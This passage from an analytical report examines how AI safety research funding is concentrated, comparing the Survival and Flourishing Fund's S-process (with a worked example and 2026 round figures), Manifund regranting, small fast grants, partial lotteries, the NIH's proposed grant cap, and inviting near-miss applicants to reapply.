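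### Crowded topics in other fields

Other fields also concentrate on a few topics, even when they have many funders. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, examined nearly 20,000 competitive grants from 15 major Danish funders. A small group of researchers and a limited set of topics received a disproportionate share of the money. Madsen and Aagaard suggest that the funders had overlapping priorities, used similar standards of excellence and did not coordinate.

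The Danish results weaken one argument for more funders in AI safety, since additional funders will not spread money over more topics if they all look for the same things.

Growth may not bring variety either. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work, so new ideas get too little attention.

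Size may not be the only cause, since a field may also run out of easy discoveries as it grows. AI safety, with 999 accepted conference papers in 2026, is still far smaller than the fields where the pattern is strongest. But its paper count has grown more than a hundredfold since 2019, and its authors compete for attention at conferences that accept about 12,000 papers a year.

### Promise, ease of measurement or funders' taste?

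A crowded topic may be the most promising one. In Kitcher's example, the best split has six of ten researchers working on approach A, so interpretability's lead isn't evidence of a mistake.

Funders' preferences explain the 2024 spending on evaluations fairly well, because funders requested that work in a call for proposals. Their preferences don't directly explain the conference papers well. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, which is ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. Interpretability had also become the largest topic two years before the 2025 call for proposals. Funders could still have influenced it indirectly, by paying for early work that made the subject respectable.

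Ease of measurement may matter more. A paper on interpretability or adversarial attacks can report results on models that anyone can download, and reviewers can compare those results with earlier ones. Work on the mathematics of goal-directed systems can rarely be tested this way. In its call, Open Philanthropy described the possibility that no current approach will work for superintelligent systems as "important and salient", yet set a high bar for new approaches. It also said that judging which approaches show the most promise is extremely hard. The high bar may reflect the difficulty of assessing such proposals rather than a belief that they matter less.

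The conference data could help separate these explanations, because the public classifications record which papers have links to safety funders. If papers with and without such links cover much the same topics, funders' preferences are probably not the main cause. Researchers could then check whether topics with established benchmarks grew faster than others that experts had rated equally promising. The ratings would have to predate the growth, since experts asked today may call a topic promising because so many people work on it.

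## Grant-making rules that concentrate or spread money

Two funders with the same budget, applicants and evaluators can distribute money very differently if they use different rules for turning many opinions into one list of grants. A rule may favour projects that most evaluators find acceptable, or projects that one evaluator loves. It may also split the budget among many people, limit how much one recipient can hold, or make close decisions at random.

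### How the S-process works

The S-process, in which "S" stands for simulation, lets evaluators with different views share one budget. In each round, the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the remaining steps when it announced that year's grants:

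1. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how the value of a further dollar falls as the applicant receives more.
2. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs.
3. Software gives the evaluators turns. At each turn, it moves a small sum from one evaluator's budget to the applicant that ranks highest on that evaluator's curves at that point.
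4. The evaluators discuss the results, revise their curves and run the simulation again, until the last meeting.
5. The funders make final adjustments and decide what to pay.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to divide among three applicants. The table shows the points of value they assign to an applicant's first, second, third and fourth $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
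|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Y | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |

On each of their first two turns, Ana gives $100,000 to X and Ben gives $100,000 to Z. Ana also gives her third $100,000 to X, where it is worth 6 points to her, compared with 5 at Y. Ben's third $100,000 is worth 6 points to him at Y and 5 at Z, so he gives it to Y. X ends up with $300,000, Z with $200,000 and Y with $100,000.

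If the fund instead averaged the two sets of values and spent the $600,000 where the averages were highest, each applicant would get $200,000. Taking turns produces less equal grants here because it favours applicants that one person is excited about, as the fund intends. The grants also depend on how much the funders trust each evaluator. If they let Ana direct $500,000 and Ben $100,000, X would get $400,000 and the others $100,000 each.

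The fund also adds a simulated evaluator that uses the mean of everyone's curves. In the 2025 round, this evaluator supplied $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The simulated evaluator gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got $1.6 million because a few evaluators valued it highly.

The curves can also favor applicants that request more money. By default, an early version of the software drew each curve as a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the amount where more money would be useless. After a grant of $100,000, the next dollar would still be worth 90% as much as the first for an applicant that could use $1 million, but nothing for one that could use only $100,000. Evaluators could bend the line, but an applicant still gained by asking for more than it needed.

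### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, more than twice the top of its planned budget range. Its three groups of evaluators, called tracks, could all fund any application. The planned budgets come from the fund and the results from Manifund.

| Evaluators | Planned | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
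| Main track (6 people) | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | $2.2 million |
| Freedom track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | $10.4 million |
| Fairness track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | $2.7 million |
| Simulated average | – | $10.40 million | – |

Three people therefore directed half the money. The S-process spread the money over more than a hundred grants, but control over those grants was much more concentrated than one would expect from a panel of twelve.

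One evaluator described the round in a post called *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to score 150–200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. Evaluators often relied on AI summaries, and the software sometimes deleted their notes. Applicants waited five months for a decision.

Some curves also did not match what evaluators believed. One evaluator's curves fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant, which amounted to a cap on grants, until the post's author objected. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the choice had made more sense in context.

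The fund's operator corrected several details in a reply. Evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and the edit log showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. Applications had risen from about 120 to 200 in a year. Applicants in a hurry could get a Speculation Grant, which any one of about 40 trusted people can approve alone. These people approved more than $8 million in April and May.

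In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the post's specific criticisms were valid but took a more positive view overall. He had evaluated grants for the fund four times and found that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications at once. He would also have been happy for his choices to receive far more money.

If twelve evaluators had each worked the expected 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 an hour. If they had worked three times as long, the rate would still have been nearly $60,000, about the same as Coefficient's most optimistic estimate for a new member of its AI staff. Weak vetting is therefore a fair objection to the S-process, but large foundations face a similar problem. Even the critical evaluator guessed that the fund's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

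Temporary evaluators have other limits. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that a foundation's permanent staff can follow a grantee for years and attach conditions to its money. Someone from the fund replied that three to six evaluators usually return each year. Another commenter pointed out that temporary evaluators can't decide that a project should exist and promise to fund whoever starts it. That limit may help explain why the S-process has made no grant like Coefficient's $160 million to Resolution, though the fund's smaller budget is a simpler explanation.

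Lightcone Commons, a new platform that splits costs between donors, uses a revised S-process. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and they earn 2% of the money they direct (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If the first round distributes the expected $45 million, its fifteen evaluators could earn $60,000 each on average. The fee pays for more careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like. By 1 November the platform had published no results, so outsiders could not measure how widely it had spread the money.

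### Regranting

Regranting divides a budget among individuals, each of whom can approve grants alone. Manifund, which has run such a programme since 2023, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. It reasons that most people who know a field have noticed a few good opportunities that others have missed, and will fund those first.

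For example, one Manifund regrantor gave the researcher Rob Long $7,200 so he could study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded the nonprofit Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. A grantmaker who has to give away $500,000 a day could hardly justify spending an hour on a $7,200 grant. Manifund picked this case from its successes, so it doesn't show how often regrants turn out this well.

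Manifund's last full cycle concentrated money more than the S-process did, even though dividing the budget among many people should spread it. From April 2025 to June 2026, Manifund's regrantors gave about $2 million to 88 projects, according to its list of grants. The nine largest recipients got 58% of the money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which had 88 grants, the nine largest got 35%. The HHI was about 600 for the regrants and 235 for the fund.

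Regrants were concentrated partly because the regrantors chose the same projects. Five of them backed Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought received $365,000, or 18% of the total. Seven of the eight largest recipients had more than one backer. This may be because the regrantors all recognised good work or because they know the same people. One regrantor had meant to fund individuals who study scheming by AI systems, but gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure.

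Shared networks can cancel much of the benefit of having many decision-makers. Suppose each of the 40 people who approve Speculation Grants has a 5% chance of liking an unusual project. If they all read the application and judge it independently, the project has an 87% chance of finding at least one supporter, compared with 5% if they all think alike. Real decision-makers are somewhere in between.

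Some evaluators also work for more than one funder. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now evaluate them for Lightcone Commons. Only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million in 2025 came from the track on which Soares served, so there is no sign that he directed the money to his own organisation. But evaluators who misunderstand an applicant at one funder may do so again at the other.

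Manifund gives more money to regrantors who make exciting grants. It can take years to tell whether research was valuable, so this rule could give larger budgets to regrantors whose early choices merely attracted other funders, and their advantage could grow over time. With $5 million, Manifund would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 newer ones with $50,000 each, so the newer regrantors would control a quarter of the initial budgets.

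### Fast small grants

A limit on grant size guarantees that a budget reaches many recipients. The public database grantmaking.ai planned grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for its first round, so its $1 million had to support at least 20 projects. It funded 33 of its 581 applications (5.7%), including 36% of the 91 that reviewers had endorsed.

Low success rates are expensive for applicants. If each of the 581 applications took four hours, and applicants' time is worth $50 an hour, applying cost about $116,000, or nearly 12% of the money on offer. Shorter forms reduce this cost. Applications for BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000, take about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average.

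Such quick decisions leave little time for vetting. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a wasted $3,000, since a thorough investigation could cost a large part of that sum. Work that could cause harm needs more vetting, because the size of a grant does not limit the damage.

Another objection is that small grants cannot build an organisation. The average grant from grantmaking.ai, about $30,000, might pay one researcher for a few months. BlueDot tries to fill this gap with Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which last 6 to 12 months and can come with introductions to Coefficient Giving and Longview. A new group could in principle start with a Seed Grant and then move to Coefficient's programme for founders, which starts at $200,000.

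The number of groups that do so is unknown. BlueDot reports that the 50 participants in its past incubator weeks have raised more than $10 million from others, but it selected those people for their promise, so they might have raised much of the money anyway. Until more groups take that step, small grants will add recipients but have little effect on the field's HHI. The whole grantmaking.ai round was about 0.05% of the AI safety funding that Manifund expects for 2026.

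### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best ones outright, and draw lots among those they cannot tell apart. The draw affects how evenly money is spread only over several rounds, because within a single round the same number of applicants win the same sums.

Suppose that 20 equally good applicants compete for ten equal grants every year for five years. If reviewers choose the same ten people every year, those ten receive five grants each and the others receive none. With a lottery, each applicant has a 3% chance of receiving nothing in five years. The Gini coefficient for any one year is 0.50 under both rules. Over five years, it is still 0.50 with the reviewers but about 0.24 with the lottery.

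The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000, by lottery. A panel first checks that each proposal is viable and could transform its field. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% accepted random selection for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% favoured it for other types of grant. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when proposals near the funding cutoff are too close to separate.

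In 2022, the British Academy began a trial that used a lottery in awarding research grants of up to £10,000, and it reported that the awards then reached a wider range of people and institutions. The range of applicants also widened, so the lottery may explain only part of the change. These results don't show whether lotteries lead to better or worse research.

A lottery wastes information if reviewers can tell which proposals are better. It can also treat dissimilar proposals as equal. A proposal that every reviewer finds decent may have the same average score as one that half of them love, but the S-process would favour the second. Lotteries therefore suit small grants with many similar applicants better than grants for whole organisations. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own search, so it usually has no pool of applicants to draw from.

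A lottery would also have helped grantmaking.ai measure cumulative advantage. If it had drawn 33 winners at random from its 91 endorsed projects, the winners and losers would have differed only by chance. Three such rounds would produce enough winners and losers to detect an advantage as large as the one in the Netherlands, without comparing applicants' scores.

### The NIH's proposed cap

In 2017 the NIH proposed to limit how much grant support one investigator could have. Its Grant Support Index gave 7 points to a standard research grant, fewer to smaller types and more to larger ones. The limit was 21 points, or three standard grants.

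Lauer and Roychowdhury write that the cap was highly controversial and that the NIH replaced it with funding aimed directly at early-career investigators. Critics had argued that the cap would penalise productive laboratories and discourage collaboration, because joining a shared grant would use up a scientist's points.

The cap might also have missed many of the best-funded investigators. In 2020, 1,350 of the 34,936 investigators in Lauer and Roychowdhury's data (3.9%) led four or more grants. A simple limit of three grants would have affected this group, but 89% of them were outside the top 1% by funding, and 59% of the top 1% had three grants or fewer. The points system would have limited some of that 59%, because large grants scored higher, but a cap in dollars, such as the one Wahls proposed, would limit funding more directly.

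The early-career programme may have helped. The proportions of early-, middle- and late-career investigators stabilised at about the time it began, after years in which the workforce had aged. The share of money going to the top 1% also fell somewhat after 2017. But the NIH's budget and other things also changed in those years, so the timing is only weak evidence that the programme caused these changes.

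A cap would be harder to justify for AI safety organisations. Research that needs a large computing budget may achieve nothing below a minimum size, as in the allocation model, so a cap could rule it out. Organisations could also evade the cap by dividing into separate projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already accepts several applications from one large organisation if each has its own team and plan.

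### Inviting near-miss applicants to return

Traag and colleagues found that past winners in public science gain mainly by applying more often. If the same is true in AI safety, the cheapest way for funders to weaken cumulative advantage is to tell applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came and ask them to apply again.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its simulation with an extra $5 million in the budget, then published a list of the groups that would have received more so that other donors could consider them. Its evaluators change from round to round, so a rejected group has good reason to try again, but it must fill out a long new application each time.

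Lightcone Commons spared some applicants from having to apply again by importing recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Grantmaking.ai had endorsed 58 projects that it did not fund. In the model by Traag and colleagues, 29% of losers and 36% of winners apply again. If a friendly letter raised the rate for the 58 projects from 29% to 36%, about four more would reapply, and one or two of those would win at the earlier success rate for endorsed projects. If all 58 entered the next round automatically, there would be about 41 more applicants than at the 29% rate, and perhaps 15 more winners if the budget grew to pay for them. With a fixed budget, the additional winners would take money from other applicants.

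When funders share applications, evaluators may copy each other's judgments. Lightcone Commons plans to show evaluators earlier comments about an applicant, so one negative comment could lead many of them to reject the applicant. Evaluators could avoid this by recording their own opinion before they read anyone else's.

More applications would also add to the workload that strained the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Funders can limit the added work by inviting only the applicants who nearly won funding to reapply. At grantmaking.ai, that would mean inviting 58 of the 548 projects it turned down.
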